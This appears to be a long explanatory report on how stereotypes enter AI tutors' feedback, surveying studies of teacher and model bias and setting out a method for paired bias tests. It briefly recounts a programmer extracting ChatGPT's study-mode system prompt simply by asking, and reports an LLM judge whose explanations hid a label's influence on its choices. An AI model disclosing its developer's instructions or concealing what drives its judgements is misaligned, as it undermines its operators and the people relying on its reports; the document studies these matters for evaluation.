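# Bias and stereotypes in AI tutors: testing, prompting and monitoring

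## How LLM tutors work and how stereotypes enter their teaching

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. An LLM tutor combines such a model with instructions and other software to explain material, ask questions, give feedback or advise students. Some LLM tutors are separate products. Khanmigo is built into the practice exercises of the non-profit Khan Academy, and US school districts are piloting tools such as Brisk and MagicSchool for feedback on writing. Other tutors are a setting inside a general chatbot. The selling point of LLM tutors is that they adapt to the student. Because of this ability, a tutor can also teach the same material differently depending on who the student appears to be, and stereotypes about sex, race, first language or disability can enter its feedback and advice.

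Most American teenagers now use AI for schoolwork, but few use a purpose-built tutor. For Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), the research organisation NORC surveyed 1,017 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026, and 70% reported using AI for schoolwork. Among those users, 68% named general tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and only 14% (about one in ten of all the teenagers surveyed) named tutors such as Khanmigo. Surveys from 2025 used different questions and produced lower figures. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found in *How Teens Use and View AI* that 54% of US teens had used chatbots for help with schoolwork by autumn 2025, and that 10% did all or most of their schoolwork with such help. A RAND survey that also covered college students found that the share using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December, according to eSchool News' *Student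 use of AI for homework rises* (2026).

Having access to a tutor also doesn't mean that students use it. Khan Academy's *Imagine a world where every learner thrives* reports that about 2.0 million people had access to Khanmigo in the 2024–25 school year. The following year it averaged 269,000 interactions each weekday, but only around 15% of students with access engage with it, according to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*. Far more teenagers therefore get help from a general chatbot than from a tutor that their school might have vetted.

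### One exchange, and where identity gets in

The simplest way to build a tutor is to write instructions for a general model. OpenAI did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT's study mode, which *Introducing study mode* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes to "custom system instructions" that the company wrote with teachers and other specialists. Such a system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before the student's messages. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) got ChatGPT to print what appears to be the study mode prompt by asking for it. Under the rules in Willison's extract, the model should find out the student's goals and grade level, and pitch its explanations at a tenth-grader if the student doesn't answer. It should also use scaffolding, which means helping the student through a problem with hints and small steps without giving the answer away.

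A dedicated tutor adds material about the exercise and the student. When a student answers incorrectly, Khanmigo receives the question, the worked solution and the student's answer, according to a summary of a conference talk by AI Engineer (2024). Khan Academy has since started giving it information about the student's mastery of the skill and its prerequisites.

Take an invented case. Lucía, an eighth-grader, is writing a letter to her principal about phones in class. Before the model produces anything, the software joins several pieces into one long input:

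- the system prompt, which describes a patient writing tutor and asks for help suited to the student;
- a record from the school's database, with her first name, her grade, her recent marks and a field that reads "English learner: yes";
- a note from her teacher, "needs a lot of encouragement";
- a line stored from an earlier chat, about the Spanish-language radio show she listens to with her grandmother;
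- her message, which consists of one paragraph of the letter and the question "is this good?"

The model replies that her example is vivid and heartfelt and suggests that she check two verb endings. It does not mention that the paragraph never gives a reason for her opinion. The model might have made the same omission whoever wrote the paragraph, and we can't tell from this reply alone.

Every piece of this input contains or could contain an identity cue, meaning anything that suggests a student's group. Even the system prompt can contain one if the developer writes it for a particular school or class. The database field is an explicit cue because it states the group outright. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) used cues of this kind in an experiment on essay feedback, adding sentences such as "The student is Black / African American" to an otherwise identical prompt.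 They also report that the education industry has gained access to databases that link marks, attendance and disciplinary records with gender, race and socioeconomic status, so a developer who wants a detailed student profile often has one available.

Students also supply explicit cues. In the NORC survey, 44% of teenagers with an IEP or 504 plan (US plans that set out support for a student with a disability) had set up or adjusted an AI tool for their learning needs, compared with 34% of those without one. Some of them presumably did so by telling the tool about those needs.

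Lucía's name, the radio show and the wording of her paragraph are indirect cues, which only suggest a group. A dialect can also suggest one, as can an adjective ending in a language that marks the speaker's gender. Tan and colleagues tested four models released before 2025, including GPT-4o, and found that names alone changed the feedback less, and less consistently, than explicit statements did. But indirect cues are much harder to keep out, because many are in the work the tutor is supposed to read. Product design can also add more of them. Study mode sets its level partly from memory of previous chats, so a remark from an unrelated conversation can end up in a maths lesson. Khanmigo now prompts students to explain how they reached an answer, as Khan describes in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*. This is good teaching practice, but it also gives the model more of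 the student's own language to draw on.

### A stereotype in the content, a disparity in the teaching

A stereotype is a fixed belief about a group, applied to an individual without evidence about that individual. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. A simulated user talked about things stereotypically associated with Asians, without mentioning a background, and then asked for a story about attending a festival "from my culture". The model wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. In a tutor, the equivalent might be word problems in which the nurse is always a woman, or advice that steers a girl who is good at physics towards teaching it. Someone who knows what the student has said can spot the problem in a single reply.

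A disparity is a systematic difference in what a tutor gives to students of different groups whose work is the same. Suppose that Emily, whose record has no English learner field, submits Lucía's paragraph word for word and the tutor asks her, "What reason would convince your principal?" Emily has something to think about, while Lucía has two verb endings to fix. Neither reply contains an offensive word or a recognisable stereotype, and a teacher who read either one would probably approve it. The difference only appears when someone puts the two side by side. Even then one pair proves little, because a model's wording can vary from run to run on the same input, which is why the definition says "systematic". (Whether a given disparity is unfair is a separate matter. An English learner may well want help with verb endings.)

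A tutor's content can contain a stereotype without any disparity in its teaching, for example when the tutor gives every student the same word problem about a female nurse.

### Why the reply changes

An LLM writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes, from all the text so far, which token is likely to come next. Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025), in *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, explain that the transformer, the design underlying LLMs, gives different weights to different parts of the input according to the context. Nothing in this procedure marks Lucía's database field as an administrative detail irrelevant to her paragraph, so the field can shift the probability of every word in the reply, though its weight may be tiny. An instruction to tailor the help to the student probably makes a shift more likely, because it prompts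 the model to use whatever information it has about her.

The direction of the shift depends on what the model has learned. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note that training text comes mainly from the web and contains social biases that models can perpetuate or amplify. Delikoura and colleagues report in their review of research on LLMs in education that models also learn to associate names or dialects with particular traits and occupations.

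Testing whether biased text causes biased models is expensive, because it requires training a model again from scratch on altered text. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) used very small models and a corpus of roughly 100 million words, in which male terms were about twice as common as female ones. They measured bias by how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. In one run they added a gender-flipped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered term. The resulting model was clearly less biased than one trained on the original corpus. Duplicating the same number of random sentences instead reduced bias only a little, so most of the improvement came from the gender balance rather than the extra text. In another run they deleted all the toxic and hateful sentences, about 3.4% of the corpus, and bias fell considerably. Deleting as many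 harmless sentences had a smaller effect.

These are good experiments, and they show causation, but only in models that fill in missing words and can't hold a conversation. The score is also based on choosing between prepared sentences. Trhlik and colleagues want any promising remedy checked on larger models. The experiments are far from showing why a tutor would skip over a missing reason in Lucía's letter.

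Experimental evidence also supports a second step, in which the model uses an indirect cue to guess who the user is. Neplenbroek and colleagues built 14,000 artificial conversations in which a simulated user asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. They separately varied whether the user stated an age, gender, race or social class at the start and whether the topics fitted a stereotype. They then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to see which group the model had assigned to the user. With Gemma 2 9B, the probe detected "Asian" in 98.8% of the conversations on stereotypically Asian topics, against 7.4% of those on neutral topics, although the user had stated no race in either. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Stating an identity helped, but when the topics clashed with the user's stated gender, the probe still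 found the wrong gender in Llama up to 38.6% of the time.

The study's three models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, are small models from 2024, and the conversations had no system prompt and nothing to do with schoolwork. I wouldn't expect the percentages to carry over to a tutor of late 2026. Still, the study shows why asking a tutor what it assumes about a student is a poor way to find out. When users who had stated no identity asked "What is my race?" or "What is my gender?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers, even where the probe showed they had made the assumption.

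Beyond this, the causes are mostly conjecture. Developers usually follow the first round of training with a second, in which people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This might teach a model not to mention a user's race even though it still infers it, which would fit the gap between the probe and the answers. It might also reward warmth towards students whom the raters see as disadvantaged, and so lead to extra praise. Outsiders can't easily trace a tutor's habits back to particular texts, because the developers of the leading commercial models mostly don't disclose their training data. Disclosure would help only so much, because these collections are too large and unstructured for anyone to audit by hand, as *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) points out.

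### What teachers do

Psychologists tested how people treat students well before LLM tutors existed, and their experiments are relevant if models learn from human writing. Kent Harber of Rutgers University and colleagues ran one of the best known, *Students' race and teachers' social support affect the positive feedback bias* (2012). They gave a deliberately poor essay to 113 white teachers in two school districts in the New York area. The student's name suggested that the writer was Black, Latino or white, and the teachers believed their comments would go to that student.

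The teachers gave the essay more praise and less criticism when they thought a minority student had written it. Praising some groups' work more than the same work from others is called positive feedback bias. Teachers showed this bias towards the supposed Black student only if they lacked support from colleagues and administrators, but showed it towards the supposed Latino student whether or not they had that support.

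In *The feedback withholding bias*, Croft and Schmader (2012) measured criticism separately from praise by asking participants to highlight good and bad writing in essays supposedly written by a white or a minority student. Evaluators who avoided prejudice mainly because of how they would look to others criticized the minority student less. Giving some groups less of the criticism they could use to improve is called feedback withholding, and it is easy to miss because the student may still receive a normal amount of praise.

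Lower expectations are a third pattern. *Same Idea, Shifting Standards*, a randomised experiment with mathematics teachers, found that they expected tasks to be harder for a class described as Black or Latino than for a white one. They also tended to give Black students more positive and substantive affirmation for the same solution. Such affirmation may be worth having if it engages with a student's reasoning, unlike the empty praise that worried Harber. Other research that Tan and colleagues review links lowered expectations to stereotypes about English learners and students with learning disabilities.

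Tan and colleagues argue that LLM biases echo these patterns because the models learn from human text. That is plausible, but the resemblance doesn't prove it. Teachers' comments on essays are presumably a small part of what a model learns from, and ordinary advice to encourage struggling students could produce the same extra praise. Croft and Schmader's evaluators were also worried about seeming racist, and Harber's teachers did better when they had supportive colleagues. A model may have learned to give extra praise without having any such worry, in which case what helps teachers won't help the tutor.

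## Which differences in teaching are unfair, and what they do to learners

The tutor gave Lucía two verb endings to fix and asked Emily a question about her argument, though their paragraphs were identical. Whether that is unfair to Lucía depends on what a tutor should adapt to, and at least four answers are defensible. A tester has to choose one, or a combination, before counting anything, because a reply that is fair under one standard can be unfair under another.

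### Four standards for fair adaptation

The strictest standard is that students who submit the same work should get the same help, apart from the ordinary variation between runs. A tester can apply this standard without any theory of good teaching, and a developer can't explain a disparity away as personalisation. But students who submit the same paragraph may need different help, for example if one rushed it in ten minutes and another spent a weekend on it with a dictionary. A tutor can also meet the standard by giving everyone equally poor feedback. Mei Tan, who led the experiment on essay feedback, told The Hechinger Report that even the comments the models wrote without any description of the student were rather discouraging and focused on corrections.

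Another option is to adapt only to the ability a student has shown. This is the traditional promise of tutoring software, and some evidence supports it. Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026), in an update to Stanford University's review of AI in schools, summarise a trial in which 770 Taiwanese high school students used the same GPT-4o tutor during a five-month Python course. Some got practice problems in an order that depended on how they had been working, and the rest got a fixed order from easy to hard. Students with the adapted order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a certification test taken without the tutor, and the gains were largest for beginners and students at lower-tier schools. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas, follows a similar principle with a writing coach she built. In *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks,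 2026), she says she gives it her rubric and a goal, such as getting a student from one to three sentences up to four or five, and avoids giving it other context about the student.

However, "shown ability" often means a record that someone else made. When Tan and colleagues labelled a student as someone who "does not meet academic standards", the models responded with brief corrections, but they invited a student who "exceeds" the standards to develop the ideas in the same essay. A tutor that does this is adapting to a reputation that biased marking may have helped to create. Fitting help to ability doesn't always work, either. In a well-known experiment from 1978, children did better at a difficult construction task when the adult adjusted the help to how they were doing. *What it takes to tutor*, a preregistered replication with 285 three-year-olds, did not find that benefit. Results from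 three-year-olds doing a construction task may not apply to eighth-graders writing essays, but the principle is less secure than its popularity suggests.

The best argument for adapting to a declared need is that some needs don't show in a student's work. A student with dyslexia may hand in a clean paragraph that took three hours, and a tutor that goes only by the paragraph will never offer to read the next text aloud. If the student or a support plan has asked for this, the tutor doesn't have to guess. But often the tutor is given only a broad category. "Learning disability" covers difficulties with reading, writing and arithmetic, and Tan and colleagues' prompt includes only "a learning disability designation", without the type of difficulty, so the model has to fill in the rest and can most easily do that with a stereotype.

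Culturally responsive teaching goes further and uses a student's background on purpose. According to The Hechinger Report, many educators argue that acknowledging students' identities and experiences can increase their engagement. Supporters can also answer the strict standard by arguing that a lesson that mentions nobody's background isn't neutral. Relatedly, Tan and colleagues describe white and male identities as the unspoken norm in US schools, from which everyone else appears to depart. The main difficulty is that a good teacher learns about a student's background from the student over months, while an AI tutor may have only one word from a database. GPT-3.5, given the word "female", wrote about the benefits of service for "girls like us", and GPT-4o, given "Hispanic", suggested "family responsibilities" as an example of what else a student might have to do.

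### Three cases

We can apply the standards to real comments from Tan and colleagues' experiment. For a student labeled as an English learner, GPT-4o wrote "Remember to capitalize 'I' when you use it to refer to yourself." Without the label, a more typical comment was a request for "more specific examples or evidence". For a student with a learning disability, GPT-4o suggested "splitting this sentence into shorter ones". For a Black student, GPT-3.5 suggested considering how community service could empower "you and your peers as young Black leaders". Suppose that the English learner gets only grammar comments, and that the Black student never asked for an example about race.

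| Standard | Only grammar comments for an English learner | Shorter sentences for a student with a learning disability | Culturally themed example for a Black student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical treatment | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Shown ability | Unfair if the essay also lacks evidence | Fair if the student's own work shows the problem | Unfair, since race is not an ability |
| Declared need | Corrections are fair, silence about the argument is not | Fair if the student or support plan asks for it | Unfair without a request |
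| Culturally responsive teaching | Unfair, since it treats another language only as a source of mistakes | No clear verdict | Fair if it builds on the student's own words, disputed if it rests on the label |

The grammar comments are the easiest to judge. An English learner may want every one of them, and only a standard of identical treatment would forbid giving her more than her classmates get. But no standard justifies dropping the comments on evidence. A tutor can support her English and also ask what would convince her principal, a question she'll need English to answer.

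"Shorter sentences" can mean two things. The tutor might write its own explanations in short sentences, which changes how the student gets access to the lesson. Or it might tell the student to write shorter sentences, which changes what the student is learning to do. Tan and colleagues found both in the feedback for learning disabilities: simpler vocabulary in the comments, and calls for the student's writing to become shorter and easier to follow. A support plan that asks for plain language justifies the tutor's short sentences but has no bearing on the student's. If a sentence really is tangled, the advice to split it is good advice for anyone who wrote it. (In the same experiment, a student without the label was asked for a more precise word and a fuller explanation, which is harder work and probably more useful.)

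People will disagree most about the themed example. If the student's letter describes a youth group that she helps to run, a comment about leadership builds on what she wrote, and a culturally responsive teacher would approve. If the comment is based only on the sentence "The student is Black / African American", it is a guess about what matters to her. Some students would welcome the guess, and others would wonder why the feedback made their letter about community service into one about race.

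### A rule for sorting differences

None of the standards is enough alone, but together they suggest a workable rule. A difference is acceptable if it passes both of these checks:

1. It responds to something in this student's work, or to a specific need or interest that the student or a support plan has stated. A group label isn't enough.
2. The student still gets the most useful criticism that the same work would bring anyone else.

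Correcting Lucía's verb endings passes the first check because the mistakes are in her paragraph. The reply as a whole fails the second because the tutor never asked her for a reason. Plain-language explanations pass both for a student whose plan calls for them. The leadership comment fails the first check if it is based on the label, even when the rest of the feedback is excellent. The second check also covers the number of comments, because students will act on only so many. Five extra corrections can cause a student to miss a question about the argument, even when the tutor has included it.

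Advocates of culturally responsive teaching could object that the rule makes students ask for something a good teacher would offer. People could also dispute who may declare a need. A field that reads "English learner: yes" comes from the school, may be years old, and contains no specific request. Under the rule it counts as a label, but a teacher who filled it in to get the student language support might well see it as declaring a need.

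Differences in tone are even harder to judge. Llama 3.1 8B told a girl "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!", while GPT-4o asked a boy for additional evidence. It is unclear whether the warmth would be unfair if the girl had also been asked for evidence. Tan and colleagues count such affirmation as part of the harm because it creates an illusion of empathy while expectations shift unnoticed. A tester who cares mainly about what students can learn from the comments might not count it, or might record it separately.

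### What praise and criticism do to students

The second check gives criticism a lot of weight, so it matters how criticism affects students and how they take it. For *The mentor's dilemma*, Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) gave Black and white undergraduates detailed, largely negative comments from a white reviewer on their essays. Some students received only the criticism, some also received general praise for their enthusiasm and style, and others also read that the reviewer had high standards and believed they could meet them. Black students were more likely than white students to think the reviewer was biased when the criticism came alone, and somewhat more likely when it came with praise. The difference disappeared when the criticism came with high standards and assurance. In a second experiment, high standards without the assurance also removed the difference in suspicion, but Black students'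 motivation remained lower.

These were students' reports of how they felt. *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014) looked at what students did next. In the first study, 44 seventh-graders, half of them Black and half white, wrote an essay about a personal hero. White teachers criticised the drafts as usual, and the researchers then attached to each draft one of two notes handwritten by the teacher. One note said the teacher had given the comments "because I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them", and the other said "so that you'll have feedback on your paper". Neither the students nor the teachers knew who had which note.

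Among Black students, 64% revised their essay after the note about high expectations, compared with 27% after the neutral one. The study included only 22 Black students, so these percentages amount to about seven students against three. Among White students, the share rose from 64% to 82%, and the note's effect did not differ significantly by race. The study therefore doesn't establish that the note helps Black students more, although people often cite it as if it did.

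A year later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 44 new students and made revision compulsory. Black students who got the high-expectations note scored 11.9 out of 15 on their revised essays, against 9.5 with the neutral note, after adjustment for first drafts and other differences. Independent markers who didn't know the students also rated these essays higher. With the high-expectations note, students of both races made more than twice as many of the corrections their teachers had suggested. Trust in school, which had been falling among the Black students who trusted it least, stopped falling after that note. A later follow-up, summarised by the UT Austin College of Liberal Arts, reports fewer discipline incidents the next year and higher college enrolment more than five years later. These effects are large for a one-sentence note, and they need a much larger replication.

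The one attempt to replicate the earlier findings in a university, *Wise feedback and trust in higher education*, randomly assigned 94 undergraduates to a similar message or a control message and did not reproduce them. Trust was already high in both groups, so perhaps there was little room for the message to increase it. Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback*, have turned the idea into a training course, but their main pilot looked at the confidence and understanding of 36 teachers and did not test whether their students learned more.

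All the students in Yeager and colleagues' experiments received full criticism, whichever note came with it, so the experiments compare ways of delivering criticism and don't measure the effect of withholding it. The evidence on empty praise is also indirect. Yeager and colleagues cite experiments in which positive feedback from white evaluators lowered minority students' self-esteem under some circumstances, and they argue that overpraise can confirm a student's suspicion that little is expected of them. The finding is about self-esteem and the argument, though plausible, is about trust, so neither shows how empty praise affects what students learn.

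More criticism isn't automatically better, either. *Learning from failure* (2024) confirmed in six preregistered experiments with 1,306 participants that people who hear they have failed tend to tune out, which harms their learning. A tutor that shields some students from criticism may both spare them this effect and deprive them of information. Still, a friendly question about her reasons would not have harmed Lucía.

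It is also uncertain how far this applies when the feedback comes from a machine. The title of *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating*, a randomised comparison of feedback on argumentative essays, summarises its finding about AI feedback. The high-expectations note depended on a teacher who knew the student, and the researchers left out students with A, D or F grades because the note might have seemed insincere to them. An AI tutor that attached "I know you can do this" to every comment for every student would soon risk seeming insincere too.

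### Stereotype threat

An AI tutor could also harm learners by conveying a stereotype. Stereotype threat is the fear of being judged by a negative stereotype about one's group, and the best-known claim about it is that it lowers test performance. If so, a maths tutor whose examples suggest that girls are bad at maths could lower a girl's score even if it withheld no teaching. The early laboratory evidence looked solid. *Stereotype threat, gender and mathematics attainment* cites a meta-analysis of 47 studies in which women under threat scored 0.22 standard deviations lower on maths tests.

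Larger and stricter tests have not found this effect. In *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores*, Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2018) tested 2,064 Dutch high school students under a preregistered plan. Boys did better than girls, but National Review reports that the gap did not differ significantly between girls told that the test showed gender differences and girls told that it showed none. In *Registered Replication Report*, Stoevenbelt and colleagues (2026) had eight laboratories repeat an influential experiment from 2005. The original experiment, with 45 women, found a drop of 0.82 standard deviations. The replication, with 822 women, found a drop of 0.006, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 0.15 to a gain of 0.14. The women scored lower than the men overall, but the threat did not affect that difference. A commentary, *On the Limits of Contextual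 Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, calls the replication the most rigorous test so far of such an effect on women's maths performance.

Researchers disagree about how much of stereotype threat theory still holds. Mary Murphy, who has studied the subject for more than 20 years, argues in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated* that the experience of threat is real and nearly universal, whether or not performance drops. She adds that stereotypes about women and maths have weakened, that effects for Black students seem to persist, and that a very large test with Black students is in progress. One critic replied under the essay that the 1995 definition was about confirming the stereotype, and that separating the experience from performance changes the original claim. An early collaborator on the theory answered that it was about school achievement and dropping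 out before anyone thought of test scores. Michael Inzlicht, who won an award partly for work on stereotype threat, is now one of its best-known doubters and wrote *Is Stereotype Threat Just Vibes Now?* (2026).

The maths replications give fairly clear evidence that a stereotyped word problem from a tutor probably won't lower a girl's score on the next test through this mechanism, so a predicted drop in scores doesn't justify a bias audit. The problem might still affect whether she enjoys maths or chooses it later, which these replications did not measure. The evidence on race should improve once the results of the large study are published.

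### From biased output to worse learning

Only a few experiments have had students use a language model and looked for bias in what the students produced. Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, had 231 students write reviews of a business plan in German. One group of 52 worked in a university class with older software that suggested improvements such as shorter sentences. The other 179 took part online. Of these, 40 had no help, and the rest could accept next-sentence suggestions from a fine-tuned GPT-2 (50 students), a fine-tuned GPT-3 (44) or a standard GPT-3.5 (45).

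The researchers then scored the reviews by how often each word appeared near male and near female terms. For a word *w*, the score is log(P(*w*|male) / P(*w*|female)), so zero means that the word is equally likely to appear near either, and a positive score means that it is more likely to appear near male terms. The average was 0.065 for students without help, and −0.099, 0.115 and −0.058 for the groups with GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. None of the differences was statistically significant. However, scores varied so much within each group, with standard deviations of around 0.5, that a study with groups of this size could have missed a modest effect.

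The result is evidence that bias inside a model need not appear in every task, at least for models from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5. Wambsganss and colleagues see it as grounds for optimism about AI writing support, which is a broader conclusion than it supports. The fine-tuned GPT-2 did contain bias: in a standard test of its internal word representations, male names were much closer to career words than female names were, with an effect of 1.57 on a scale from −2 to 2. (A sentence-level version of the test found no significant bias.) But the suggestions students saw had no measurable gender bias, and the business plan was about ski instruction, a topic with little room for stereotypes. The students therefore saw no biased text they might have copied, so the study can't show what students do with biased suggestions. It also didn't measure learning.

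Broader research on AI in schools has hardly addressed the question. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, searched a collection of more than 800 papers and found 20 with strong causal evidence, none of them on students in US schools. They describe the effect of AI on educational equity as "largely unexamined". By the November update, Walker and colleagues had found 52 such papers, including five on students in US schools, but still little new evidence on whether AI reduces or reinforces inequality. The Taiwanese trial is a hopeful exception because gains were larger at lower-tier schools, but it tested the order of practice problems, not how a tutor responds to a student's identity.

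Evidence is therefore missing on how the tutor's reply affects the student's later work. Tan and colleagues have shown that a label can change the feedback on an identical essay, and Yeager and colleagues have shown, in small samples, that a teacher's framing can change what students do with criticism. No one appears to have randomised whether a tutor sees a student's real label, let the student work with the resulting feedback for some months, and then tested the student without the tutor. Such a trial might find less harm than expected. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment at a US university in which teaching assistants with AI suggestions gave nearly twice as much feedback as those without. Their students' revisions scored higher, but the students did no better on a later test. Losing a few critical comments might likewise leave later performance unchanged, though going without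 them for a whole school year may matter more than missing them once.

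## How to test a tutor for bias before students use it

A trial that follows students for months can't help a developer who must decide next week whether to release a tutor. A paired test can, because it needs only some student work and a modest amount of computing. The developer gives the tutor the same task twice, changes only the identity cue and compares the replies. This can show whether the "English learner" field changes the help Lucía gets, though not what the change does to her writing. The procedure is:

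1. Collect real tasks of the kind the tutor will handle.
2. Choose the groups to compare and the cues that will signal them.
3. Make copies of each input that differ only in the cue.
4. Run each copy more than once to learn how much replies vary by chance.
5. Choose the outcomes before looking at any results.
6. Score the replies without knowing the group.
7. Subtract within each pair and analyse the differences.
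8. Allow for the number of comparisons.

### Tasks, cues and repeats

Real student work contains digressions and half-finished arguments that invented sentences usually lack. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2026) used 600 argumentative essays from a public collection of about 24,000. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) started with 35,151 maths problems and kept 907. One requirement was that the student in an existing tutoring dialogue about the problem had made at least two mistakes, since a tutor can't do much for a student who makes none. Real essays also contain identity cues of their own. These are the same in both copies, but they can contradict the cue under test, as when a prompt describes the writer as male and the essay begins "As a girl".

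A bias test needs more than one assignment, because a tester who uses a single topic could easily mistake a pattern specific to that topic for a general one. Tan and colleagues listed the words that most distinguished feedback for each label, separately for their two writing topics. For labels about learning needs or motivation, 63–72% of the words were the same for both topics, but for race and gender only 24–38% were. The true overlap is higher because the count missed near-synonyms.

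The choice of cue depends on what information the tutor will receive in use. An explicit cue gives the clearest test of cause and suits a product that reads a school database. If the tutor won't receive this information explicitly, names or dialect are more realistic. But a name suggests several things at once. Zhao and colleagues also used only four names (Michael, Jessica, Wei and Ji-Yoon), so a reaction to the name "Wei" would look like a reaction to Asian boys. Using several names per group would solve this. Du and colleagues changed the name, pronouns and type of school together, from John at an all-boys school to Emily at an all-girls school. Teachers may well write prompts like that, but the test can't separate the effects of the three cues.

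The tester also has to decide what to compare the label with. Tan and colleagues compared "Black" with "White", but "English language learner" with no label. The software would send no label for Emily, so the second comparison matches real use, but it mixes the effect of being an English learner with the effect of any remark about the student. A third copy with an irrelevant remark, such as "The student sits near the window", would separate the two. It also helps to include a difference the tutor *should* respond to, such as beginner versus expert, because a measure that doesn't detect it is unlikely to detect anything subtler. Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, added "beginner", "average" and "expert" students to their list of 27 demographic descriptions.

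Students belong to several groups at once, so testing one label at a time will miss effects that appear only in combination. But there can be too many combinations to test them all. *Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) had 5,184 possible profiles for Indian students alone and sampled 100 of them. A sensible order is to test single labels first, then the few combinations that are common among the tutor's actual students.

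Changing only the cue is harder in an essay than in a database field. Du and colleagues swapped gendered words using a list of 192 pairs and checked every replacement by hand, but in one of their examples "Seagoing Cowboys" still became "Seagoing Cowgirls". The Seagoing Cowboys were a real group who took livestock to Europe after the Second World War, so the swap added a factual mistake that a tutor could rightly correct.

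A tutor's replies can differ between labels by chance, so a test needs repeats. Suppose the tutor asks for the missing reason in 60% of its replies to Lucía's paragraph, whatever the label. Then 48% of pairs of replies (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) will differ on this point even without bias. To measure this baseline, Du and colleagues sent 300 unchanged essays through each model again. Weissburg and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues instead set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero. This requires fewer runs and reduces random variation, but students usually get replies at the default setting, so it is better to test at that setting and repeat.

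The same example shows how many essays a test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap *g* at the usual 5% threshold, the number of pairs is roughly

*n* = (2.8 × *s* ÷ *g*)²

where *s* is the standard deviation of the paired differences. Here *s* is √0.48, or about 0.69, so detecting a gap of ten percentage points takes about 380 essays. For word counts, Tan and colleagues found that about 90% of their top 20 words were statistically significant with 300 essays and all of them with 600. When nobody knows *s* in advance, a pilot can supply it. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), a test of whether LLMs mark a text differently when its filename changes, used a pilot to arrive at 152 requests for each model, document and filename.

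### What to score, and who should see the label

The most important outcome is whether the student still gets the most useful criticism, which follows from the rule for sorting differences. For Lucía's tutor, this could be a yes-or-no question, "Does the reply ask for the missing reason?" For conversations, Zhao and colleagues score each tutor turn on whether it addresses the student's mistake, gives away the answer, asks a smaller question, leaves the student with something to do and softens its corrections. Their definitions are strict, so a smaller question doesn't count if the tutor answers it in the same turn.

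Zhao and colleagues also count turns, words and question marks. These counts are easy to collect and require no judgement, but more words aren't better or worse in themselves. The counts are useful mainly as a check on the scored outcomes, which should decide whether the tutor passes. The tester should choose those outcomes before the test, because with twenty measures, one will usually look alarming by chance.

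Whoever scores the replies, whether a person or software, shouldn't see the label. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six older models to choose the better of two texts and swapped made-up labels between them. When the labels gave the years 1950 and 2025, GPT-4o's choices on factual answers shifted by 30 percentage points towards the "newer" text, and its explanations never mentioned the date. Labels about the author's education also had strong effects, while gender labels had little effect. Because a scorer's explanation may not reveal a label's influence, leaving the label out is safer than asking the scorer to ignore it.

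Blinding scorers to the label does not always work, because a comment about "young Black leaders" reveals it. The tester can record such phrases as a separate outcome, then mask them before anyone scores the rest.

### From replies to numbers

**Readability grade level** estimates how many years of US schooling a text demands. The best-known formula, Flesch–Kincaid, is

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

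Weissburg and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both average it with two similar indices, the Gunning Fog and the Coleman–Liau. They treat a score of 8 as middle-school prose and 13 as college text. The measure is quick and easy to reproduce, but it doesn't assess content. Gupta and colleagues print two explanations of the same circuit problem, one scoring 18.66 for a well-off student at an elite Indian institute and one scoring 8.42 for a disabled student from a low-income rural family. Much of the first consists of equations and headings without full stops, which a formula can count as very long sentences. A readability index also can't detect the error in both explanations, which find the capacitor's voltage by subtracting the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200, a method that is wrong for alternating current.

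**Mean absolute bias** and **maximum difference bias** summarise the gaps among several groups. Let *F*(*s*) be the average score for group *s*, for example its mean grade level. Weissburg and colleagues first standardise it:

*Z*(*s*) = (*F*(*s*) − mean of *F* across the groups) ÷ (standard deviation of *F* across the groups)

Mean absolute bias is the average of |*Z*(*s*)|, which shows how far a typical group is from the overall average. Maximum difference bias is the largest *Z*(*s*) minus the smallest.

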